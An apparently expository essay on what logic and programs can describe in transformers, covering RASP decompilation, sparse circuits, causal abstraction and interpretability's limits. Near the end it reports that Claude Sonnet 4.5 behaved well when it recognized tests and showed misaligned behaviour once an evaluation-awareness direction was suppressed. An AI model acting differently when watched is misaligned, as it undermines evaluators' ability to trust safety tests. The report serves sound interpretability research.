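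In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the latest earlier step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol it wrote then. An induction head similarly looks up an earlier match and copies what is stored there.

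PTIME also has a matching logic. It extends first-order logic with definitions that refer to themselves and are applied repeatedly until nothing new follows. "Provable" has such a definition in deduction problems with if-then rules, and deciding what is provable in these problems is as hard as any problem in PTIME. Theorists generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, though according to Kolaitis and Sengupta this was still unproved in August 2026. If it is smaller, no log-precision transformer can solve every such deduction problem in one pass.

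Blank tokens, like the filler numbers that helped Gemini 3 Pro with two-step recall, are less powerful than written steps because they do not let one result feed into the next. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a model with blank tokens can go beyond TC⁰ without writing steps if it repeats a block of its layers more times on longer inputs.

Tests of pretrained models broadly agree with the theory. Altabaa and colleagues gave five of them short tasks with reasoning switched off. When inputs reached 128 items, the models reliably solved only tasks that required checking whether a particular item was present. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size, but not binary addition or brackets.

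### From possible weights to trained ones

A lower bound shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. When Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on parity with a large set of eight-symbol strings, accuracy was only 50 to 59 percent even on the training examples. Lack of expressive power is an unlikely explanation for strings this short, so the problem seems to lie in training.

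In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed an explanation for why transformers have trouble learning parity. Switching any one symbol from a to b or from b to a changes the parity, so the answer is as sensitive to the input as it can be. They proved that a transformer computing such a function is also very sensitive to small changes in its weights. The weights that work are therefore isolated and hard for gradual training to find. Changing one symbol seldom changes which symbol is in the majority, and transformers learn the majority task easily.

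Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with what small transformers learned on 19 tasks. C-RASP predicted 16 outcomes correctly, linear temporal logic 15 and TC⁰ only 10. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Some correct predictions, such as those for parity, had the wrong explanation. Linear temporal logic wrongly implies that majority is hard, because it describes transformers with hard attention, which cannot count.

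C-RASP has the opposite weakness. It counts well but cannot look things up by content. It cannot express what a single induction head computes, although small transformers learn to compute it. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that for one family of lookup tasks, C-RASP programs must grow exponentially with the length of the key, while the width a softmax head needs grows only linearly.

Li and Cotterell's experiments seem to support their theorem more strongly. They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For every task that their logic can express, at least one training run reached 100 percent accuracy. No run did so on any other task. The best result was 52.1 percent on parity and 64.8 percent on a task that depends on the last symbol.

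However, these strings were short enough for attention to cover every position without any weight rounding to zero, so fixed precision alone cannot explain the failures. Altabaa and colleagues also trained a model without position encodings that handled balanced brackets, a language the "earlier" logic cannot express, in strings of up to 256 symbols. Only one of five runs succeeded, so training again seems to matter more than expressive power.

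The theorem's assumptions also exclude attending specifically to the position just before the current one, as previous-token heads do in ordinary models. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* notes that a logic with only "earlier" cannot define the strings that end in *a*, because it would have to refer to the position just before the end. Position encodings make it easy to pick out the previous position.

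### Why the formulas are unreadable

The bracket program is readable because Yang and Chiang wrote the program first and derived the weights from it. Translating a trained model has to start from the weights. Chiang and colleagues write a separate formula for every bit of every activation. A model with the dimensions of Pythia-1b and 16-bit numbers would need 2,048 × 16 × 16 = 524,288 formulas for the residual stream alone, counting its values after all 16 layers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) translates transformers into C-RASP and also gives every bit of every dimension its own program line.

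The individual formulas can also be enormous, because Chiang and colleagues express an operation on two numbers by listing every possible pair of inputs. For two 16-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion pairs. Shorter formulas may exist for some operations, but Chiang and colleagues do not look for them in the proof.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) constructed hard-attention transformers whose smallest equivalent formulas in linear temporal logic are exponentially larger than the transformers themselves. They also proved that an equivalent formula never has to be more than exponentially larger. As a consequence, it can take an enormous amount of computation to decide whether such a transformer accepts any string, or whether two of them accept the same strings. These are worst cases, and a particular trained model could be much simpler.

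Even a short translation may explain very little. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, for any log-precision transformer, first-order formulas can define two integers from the input such that the transformer's answer is one binary digit of their quotient. This follows because integer division is among the hardest problems their logic can express. The statement holds whatever the weights are, so it does not describe how any particular model works.

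Theorists have also proposed formalisms other than logic. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) interprets each layer as a step of probabilistic inference, but its proof requires a special kind of feed-forward layer that current language models do not use.

The theorems are most useful for ruling out mechanisms. If a model used only hard attention and had no position encodings, no choice of weights would let it compute parity in one pass, so researchers would not need to look for a parity circuit in it. Finding out which formula a trained model follows requires evidence about that model, such as a short program that researchers recover from it and test on longer inputs.

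## Recovering readable programs from trained transformers

A short program can describe a computation as exactly as a logical formula and is often easier to read. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Researchers soon learned to turn RASP programs into transformers. Recovering a readable program from an ordinary trained transformer remained an open problem until 2026.

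### Three operations

A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once and keeps one value at each position. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as feed-forward layers do. The select operation compares positions in pairs and marks the pairs that pass a test. The aggregate operation then averages the values at the marked positions. Together, select and aggregate do the work of an attention head. In this example, the test is whether the key is smaller than the query:

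```
keys:  0, 1, 2        values:  10, 20, 30

                 select               aggregate
query 1:     yes   no    no              10
query 2:     yes   yes   no              15
query 3:     yes   yes   yes             20
```

RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each test in a RASP program can involve only two positions, because an attention score depends on one query and one key. Despite these limits, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs that sort, match any number of bracket types, and draw logical inferences from expressions in the input.

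In a later dialect, three lines are enough to find the most frequent character in a string:

```
a1          =  aggregate(all positions so far, token)
logits      =  10,000 × a1
prediction  =  softmax(logits)
```

Each token is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place for its character, so the average gives each character's share of the string. For "obro", a1 is 50 percent "o", 25 percent "b" and 25 percent "r". The last two lines turn the largest share into a near-certain prediction of "o".

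### Why trained models might contain such programs

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know in advance what each part does. They are not evidence about what training produces, since a person chose the algorithm. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed a modified transformer that learns its algorithm by gradient descent and then converts automatically into a readable program. But this architecture can only learn readable programs, so it does not show what an ordinary transformer would learn.

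Length generalization gives a reason to expect short programs in ordinary transformers too. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short program in a restricted form of RASP. A program for copying or counting works the same way at every length, so a network that had learned one would have nothing new to learn for longer inputs. Later research found that having a program in C-RASP, the counting language, predicts fairly well which tasks transformers generalize on. A network could still behave as predicted without containing the program.

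### From weights to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to decompile small GPT-2-style transformers, which means recovering a program from the weights. They first trained each transformer on a single task with inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested it on inputs of up to 150.

The method begins by rewriting the model as an equivalent program in a dialect called D-RASP, whose aggregate operation uses softmax weights as real attention does. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, and D-RASP gives each contribution its own variable. One variable holds the current token and another the position. Others hold the tokens that one head copied, or what a later head copied from that head. Most variables therefore remain readable lists of tokens or positions, and the weight matrices become part of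 the operations.

This rewriting requires an assumption about layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. Layer normalization divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the contributions at once, so the method can't separate them. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a learned constant. If this changes the model's outputs too much, decompilation fails.

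The exact program can be extremely long. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so 2,000 variables reach the fourth layer. Each head there needs a separate select operation for every pair of variables, or 4 million operations per head. The exact program for one such model has 16,201,616 lines.

Most of these lines have no effect on the output. To find the ones that do, the researchers attach a trainable gate to each connection. A closed gate replaces the connection's value with a constant. Training penalizes every open gate while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. Training starts with connections between whole components, then moves to individual variables only for the components that remain, so the method never has to write out all 16 million lines.

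The researchers next replace learned matrices with primitives from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". Feed-forward operations have their own primitives, including one that keeps only the largest entry in a list. If no primitive works, the researchers simplify the matrix or inspect the operation on sample inputs. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of select operations, 30 percent of the projections onto output tokens and 19 percent of feed-forward operations.

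Huang and colleagues accept a program if its predictions match the model's on at least 90 percent of inputs, and choose the shortest one that does. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position scored in training. For two of the published programs, adding primitives lowered the match to 80 and 86 percent, though other models trained on the same tasks gave programs that stayed above 90 percent.

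### Which models they could decompile

For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalized to longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues decompiled a model for each. They could not decompile the models for the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. They also trained models on 17 formal languages, where the task is to list the symbols that may come next. They decompiled nine of the 14 models that generalized and none of the three that did not.

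The 16-million-line program for finding the most frequent character shrank to the three lines shown above. The 56-line program from a one-layer model for the same task shrank to an equivalent three lines. Three of the nine successes with formal languages are less impressive because their programs never look at earlier positions. One of these, for strings of a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's, only needs a table of which letters can follow the current one.

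In the five formal-language models that generalized but did not decompile, layer normalization could not be made linear. The complexity of the language does not explain this, since the method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but failed for those nested up to three deep. It also failed for strings that end in a 0 followed only by 2s, a language that C-RASP cannot express. That model still got every test string of up to 150 symbols right, so it generalized at these lengths without a C-RASP program for the task, though harder test strings might have exposed errors.

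Training ten models per task from different random starting weights also produced exceptions:

| Task | Models that generalized | Models decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of two symbols | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no token repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no pair repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
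| Counting up between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Part of the link between generalization and readability may come from how the researchers compared programs with models. A program has to reproduce the model's behaviour on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including any errors the model makes beyond 50. Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and repeated the comparison on only the shorter ones. This allowed three of the models to be decompiled, but not the other three, whose mechanisms seem to be complicated even where they give the right answers.

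### A copying program

One of the extracted programs copies a list in which no token occurs twice. Given 1, 3, 4, 2 and a separator, the model has to write 1, 3, 4, 2 again. In slightly simplified notation, the program is:

```
s1          =  select(positions, where key = query − 1)
a1          =  aggregate(s1, token)                        the previous token
s2          =  select(where the key's a1 = the query's token)
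a2          =  aggregate(s2, token)                        what came next last time
logits      =  10,000 × a2 + a constant favouring the end marker
prediction  =  softmax(logits)
```

This is the induction mechanism, which the method recovered without being set up to look for it. After the model writes 3, s2 finds the position whose previous token was 3, and a2 copies the 4 stored there. Copying starts at the separator, where s2 selects the token that followed the start marker. It stops after the final 2. The token that followed 2 earlier is the separator, which the program cannot output, so the constant makes the program output the end marker.

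The two select operations correspond closely to the logical sentence for induction. Attention comes closer than usual to "there exists" because no token repeats within the list, so there is never more than one continuation to copy. The primitives also use scores of 10,000, which put practically all the attention on a match. The learned matrices have the same pattern but are less tidy, so the program is a slightly idealized version of the model. It agrees with the model on 94 percent of inputs.

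To copy a sequence in which single tokens can repeat but pairs cannot, the program has to match two tokens at once. One model changed how it did this during training. At step 3,300, it used one select operation for each token and added their scores, so a position that matched both scored highest. By the end of training, a feed-forward layer combined three neighbouring tokens into a single value, and one select operation compared these values. Both versions compute an "and", and the model copied almost perfectly throughout.

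Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to tell such versions apart using activations, without extracting a program. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. They compiled each program into a model and made 100 variants of each model by changing parts that do not affect the answer. Their measure is based on how well a linear map predicts one model's activations from another's. Pairs of models with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01.

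### A bracket program and its formula

In the language of brackets nested at most four deep, the model has to give the symbols allowed next. Its program has four lines:

```
a1          =  aggregate(all positions so far, token)
new_a1      =  elementwise operation on a1
logits      =  new_a1
prediction  =  sigmoid(logits)                      each symbol with a positive logit is allowed
```

The first line gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The start marker occurs exactly once, so comparing the other shares with its share is equivalent to counting the brackets. After four opening brackets, for example, opening brackets make up 80 percent and the start marker 20 percent. The logit is −9.6 for another opening bracket, 6.2 for a closing bracket and −9.1 for the end of the string, so only a closing bracket is allowed.

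The elementwise operation is a fitted function that no primitive could replace. By inspecting its outputs on sample inputs, Huang and colleagues found that it applies three conditions:

```
"(" may come next      if   #( − #) < 4
")" may come next      if   #( > #)
the string may end     if   #( = #)
```

The program matches the model on 99 percent of inputs. The programs for depths two and twelve use the same idea but are messier. They give opening and closing brackets unequal weight and correct for this in later lines.

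The programs recovered for two other formal languages also have a clear logical reading. In one language, the letters allowed next depend on whether a "d" has already occurred. An attention head attends to any "d", and the output depends on whether there is one, which is a direct use of "∃". In the other, the model must determine whether a string of a's has even length, and its program does this by comparing the current position with that of the start marker.

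### The theorem connecting these programs to C-RASP

Huang and colleagues proved that a fragment of D-RASP defines the same functions as C-RASP. Programs in this fragment do not use positions, and they round the results of aggregate and elementwise operations to a fixed number of bits. Every entry in their select and output matrices must be minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction. Softmax exponentiates scores, so a score of log 2 gives a position twice the weight of a score of 0, and a score of minus infinity gives it none. Each average is then a ratio of weighted counts, which C-RASP can compare.

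The bracket program meets these conditions after a small change to its matrix entries. The copying program does not, because it uses positions to find the previous token. The theorem therefore shows that some of the extracted programs are equivalent to logical formulas, while the copying program only resembles one.

Unlike the weights that theorists construct to match a formula, the bracket model's weights came from ordinary training. Three short comparisons describe almost everything the model does on random strings of up to 150 symbols, though these tests don't prove the match for strings of every length. The number of lines in a D-RASP program also doesn't grow with the width of the residual stream, which removes one cause of unreadable translations. Models with 16 and 256 dimensions gave essentially the same majority program.

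All these models are far simpler than a language model. They have at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions, and each learned one task. They also use absolute position encodings, which assign a learned vector to each position, whereas most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, which contains so much grammar and world knowledge. They suggest that language models may contain small programs for particular tasks, as induction heads indicate, but they have not tried to extract any.

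### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to make a model easier to read while training it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

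The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

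One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has a predicate for "is a quote", a two-valued state for the quote's type, and a copying step that makes the closing quote match.

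A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head responds only if the average is high enough. The threshold is nearly fixed, whereas the four-deep bracket program compares shares that all shrink at the same rate. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10 tokens. The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model does. They also made the model fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This mistake could be predicted from the circuit but not from the formula "close with two brackets if the depth is two".

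Other circuits were harder to read. In some, a concept was spread over several neurons that also had other functions, and some features carried information in how strongly they were active as well as in whether they were active. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights instead of circuits. In a dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. The study compared dense models, including Pythia-70m, with sparse models trained on code and on simple stories. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

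Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a given model size, sparser weights make the model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models do better on both counts, but the researchers have not been able to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the ability of the best dense ones.

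They therefore also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a feature for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits suggest that the dense model represents the same properties, but they do not show that it uses the same circuits.

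## When a logical description explains a network

Any claim that a network follows a program or a piece of logic depends on a mapping that specifies which internal states count as which values. "C is true" might correspond to one active neuron, or to a complicated pattern across a whole layer. If researchers can choose the mapping freely, they may learn nothing about the network from the claim. Philosophers debated this problem in the 1980s, using rocks as the example.

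### Putnam's rock

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument step by step. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it. Call its states in the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, and define

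```
A  =  s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
B  =  s₂ or s₄ or s₆
```

Under this mapping, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any other automaton, so if running the right program is enough to have a mind, the rock has a mind.

Chalmers replies that this mapping matches only the sequence of states that actually occurred. The rule "A leads to B" has to hold however the system reaches A. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, the rock might have gone from s₁ to a state with no label. Most automata also have rules for states they do not visit on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

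Chalmers concedes that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which runs through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. For each dial setting, we can label the clock's states with a different run of the machine, until every state of the machine has been used. All the rules then hold, including those for states that never occur. Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. If an object has a dial, keeps a record of all its inputs and gives the right outputs, it implements every automaton with the same outputs. If such an object always outputs zero, it could therefore count as checking whether each input is prime before outputting zero.

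Chalmers solves this problem by requiring states with several parts. Each part must occupy its own region of the object and vary independently of the others, and every combination of parts must lead to the right next combination. Very few objects meet this requirement for a complex computation.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition* raises the concern that one system can implement several different automata at once. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* names twelve authors who have answered such arguments, generally by adding constraints on the mapping.

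Researchers who record a network's activations on some prompts and label them with the steps of an algorithm are in much the same position as Putnam, but unlike him, they can change any internal state and run the network again.

### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such interventions to define when a network implements an algorithm. They treat the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others. One function, τ, translates states of the network into values of these variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

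```
τ( Run(network changed by i) )  =  Run( algorithm changed by ω(i) )
```

That is, changing the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this requirement, the equation does not show where the network represents each variable.

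As an example, take the rules "A and B implies C" and "C and D implies E", and suppose that nothing else can make C or E true. A network of two neurons could apply them as follows:

```
algorithm:   C = A and B             E = C and D
network:     h = ReLU(a + b − 1)     y = ReLU(h + d − 1)
```

The proposed mapping is that h is 1 when C is true and 0 when C is false. To test it, we run the network on two inputs and patch h from the second run into the first:

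| Run | a | b | d | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First input, with h from the second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

E is false on both inputs but true in the patched run. The algorithm gives the same result, because setting C to true while D is true makes E true. The network and the algorithm agree for all 64 pairs of inputs.

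A rival algorithm computes F = B and D, then E = A and F. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input, so behaviour alone cannot rule out the rival. But F is false on both inputs in the table, so if h represented F, patching it would leave y at 0. Instead, y changes to 1.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network that classifies whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm has one variable for each pair. No groups of neurons corresponded to these variables, but the variables appeared once the researchers rotated the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a change of coordinates before they match the algorithm's variables to the network. The main dispute is over how complicated a change to allow.

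### When the mapping does the computing

Imagine a different network for the same two rules, which copies its inputs in the first layer and combines all three in the second:

```
h₁ = a      h₂ = b      h₃ = d      y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2)
```

We can define C as true when h₁ and h₂ are both 1. Patching these two neurons together then always gives the result the algorithm requires, although at this point only the mapping, and not the network, has computed "A and B". The rival algorithm also passes if we define F as true when h₂ and h₃ are both 1. Both accounts of the network's intermediate conclusion therefore fit perfectly, even though they are incompatible and the network has no intermediate conclusion.

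Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The inputs form a list, possibly an infinite one, as all finite texts do.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
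- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that patch in values from other inputs, the type researchers normally use. Roughly, it holds because the whole input can still be recovered from each layer's activations. An unrestricted mapping can therefore determine what the algorithm would have computed, then produce activations that lead to the required answer.

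Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings of different complexity. In one test, they used the name-completion task and an algorithm whose single intermediate variable records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They measured how often patching this variable in a Pythia model gave the output the algorithm predicted. With a nonlinear mapping, itself a neural network, the score was 100 percent even for Pythia models with random weights. Those models cannot complete names, so the ability must have come from the mapping.

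Linear mappings tracked the model's own ability more closely. The version of Pythia with 410 million weights began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and linear mappings came close to a perfect score only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

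The nonlinear mappings scored low when the test sentences used names that were absent from their training data. Geiger and colleagues make this kind of generalization central to their reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived mapping, because in principle the mapping allows someone to control the network. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. If a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, the child should also manage pairs of arrows, which a mapping that fits only shapes and faces could not predict.

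Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. Still, linearity may be the wrong restriction for some systems. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can encode an item's position in the size of a vector, which a linear mapping misses. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained language model, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

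They seem right to measure explanations by what they predict, but this means any verdict on a logical description is provisional, because a mapping that works on every sentence tried so far could fail on a new kind of sentence.

### Many accounts of one XOR network

Several descriptions can fit a network even when the mappings are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

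Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and accepted an interpretation if the gates' values were consistent with the neurons' activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 acceptable interpretations. The researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

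Logic itself supplies many of the candidates. These two formulas, for example, are equivalent:

```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

XOR can be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The two formulas describe the output equally well, but they conflict as descriptions of a mechanism because only the first has "A or B" as an intermediate step. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR with at most three levels of gates.

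The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Some of the variety is harmless, since adding an unimportant neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit, but the two algorithms do conflict.

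Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Several accounts of a network may also be equally useful for predicting or controlling it. But whether a network applies a particular rule of inference depends on which steps it takes, and the usual tests are too permissive to determine that. Méloux and colleagues experimented only on tiny networks, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large ones needs to show why.

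### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models share an interpretation, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit. If they do share one, a variant's activations should be no closer to those of its original than to those of the other model.

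Sun and Toneva tested name completion in pretrained models, in addition to their compiled sorting and counting programs. A score near 1 means that the method cannot distinguish two models. The average score was at least 0.73 within each family, GPT-2 or Pythia, and 0.13 between families. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division. If the result holds, a researcher could interpret the 160-million-weight version of Pythia and apply the findings to the 2.8-billion-weight version.

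Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with the much simpler task of naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which both depend heavily on grammar. Such comparisons might eventually help researchers break ordinary prediction into tasks they can interpret.

The method needs a circuit to start from, so any doubt about the circuit carries over to its results. It also compares activations through linear maps, which assumes an answer to the question Sutter and colleagues raised.

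### Proofs built from circuits

Another way to raise the standard is to ask what an explanation lets someone prove. Jason Gross and colleagues did this for small one-layer transformers that output the largest number in a list, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

The simplest way to prove a model's exact accuracy is to run it on every input, but four numbers with 64 possible values each already require 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. These models attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it, so a proof can bound how much attention the smaller numbers receive and how far they can shift the output. If the model still outputs the largest number in the worst case, the proof covers a whole group of inputs without running each one.

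The proof gives a looser bound because it has to assume the worst at each step, even if the worst cases never occur together. It therefore guarantees a lower accuracy than the model really has. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism, and more faithful accounts of that mechanism gave tighter bounds.

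Proof length and tightness together therefore measure how good an explanation is, and they don't depend on a choice of ablation, which makes faithfulness scores so variable. A contrived mapping would probably gain nothing on this measure, because verifying it could take as long as running the model on every input. The main obstacle to short, tight proofs is noise in the weights that follows no pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst effect of this noise at every step, and these allowances add up, presumably faster in models with many layers.

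*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, whereas ordinary methods check only samples. The method can also prove that this agreement holds under a range of changes to the activations outside the circuit, and that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. The experiments were on vision models. Such proofs establish which components are enough for a behaviour, but not whether those components compute an "and", apply a rule or do something else.

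### Beliefs and rules

Chalmers returned to these questions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he proposes interpreting AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be cooler, or thinking that rain is 70 percent likely. He challenges the field to achieve "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

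Most current methods fall short of this. An active feature for the Golden Gate Bridge shows that the concept is present, but not what the model treats as true of the bridge. Propositional probes come closer because they recover whole propositions from activations, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). However, they don't show whether the model treats a proposition as true or only encodes that it appeared in the input.

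A log of a model's beliefs would also not establish that the model applies a rule of inference. Suppose the log shows "P", then "if P then Q", then "Q". The order fits modus ponens, but the model may have recalled "Q" from training. To find out, researchers would have to remove "if P then Q" from the model's internal state and see whether "Q" disappears. Conversely, the two-layer transformer that chains implications between letters does carry out steps of modus ponens, but there is little reason to think it has beliefs about the letters.

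### Whole models and the laboratories' change of course

Researchers have partial accounts of particular behaviours in language models, but nobody has a complete account of any whole model. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have stopped making a complete account their main goal. The fullest accounts are of small networks trained for one task, such as the modular-addition network and the transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled.

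Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives several reasons for the change, starting with disappointing progress towards complete reverse-engineering. Features may be in superposition across several layers, and sparse autoencoders leave a persistent reconstruction error. Networks also compensate for damage, as the backup name movers do, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Much of the important behaviour in current models happens over long written reasoning, tool use and many turns of conversation, so a circuit for one prediction explains only a small part of it. Models designed to be readable might avoid some of these problems, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough at the largest scale.

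The team now prefers to choose a practical problem, measure progress on it and try the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. With a very incomplete understanding of the model, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

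The Google DeepMind team regards complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might prove useful, and thinks its supporters should also have to show results on practical tasks. According to the podcast host Wiblin, Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also moved away from complete reverse-engineering. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but its work on translating internal activity into text was going well.

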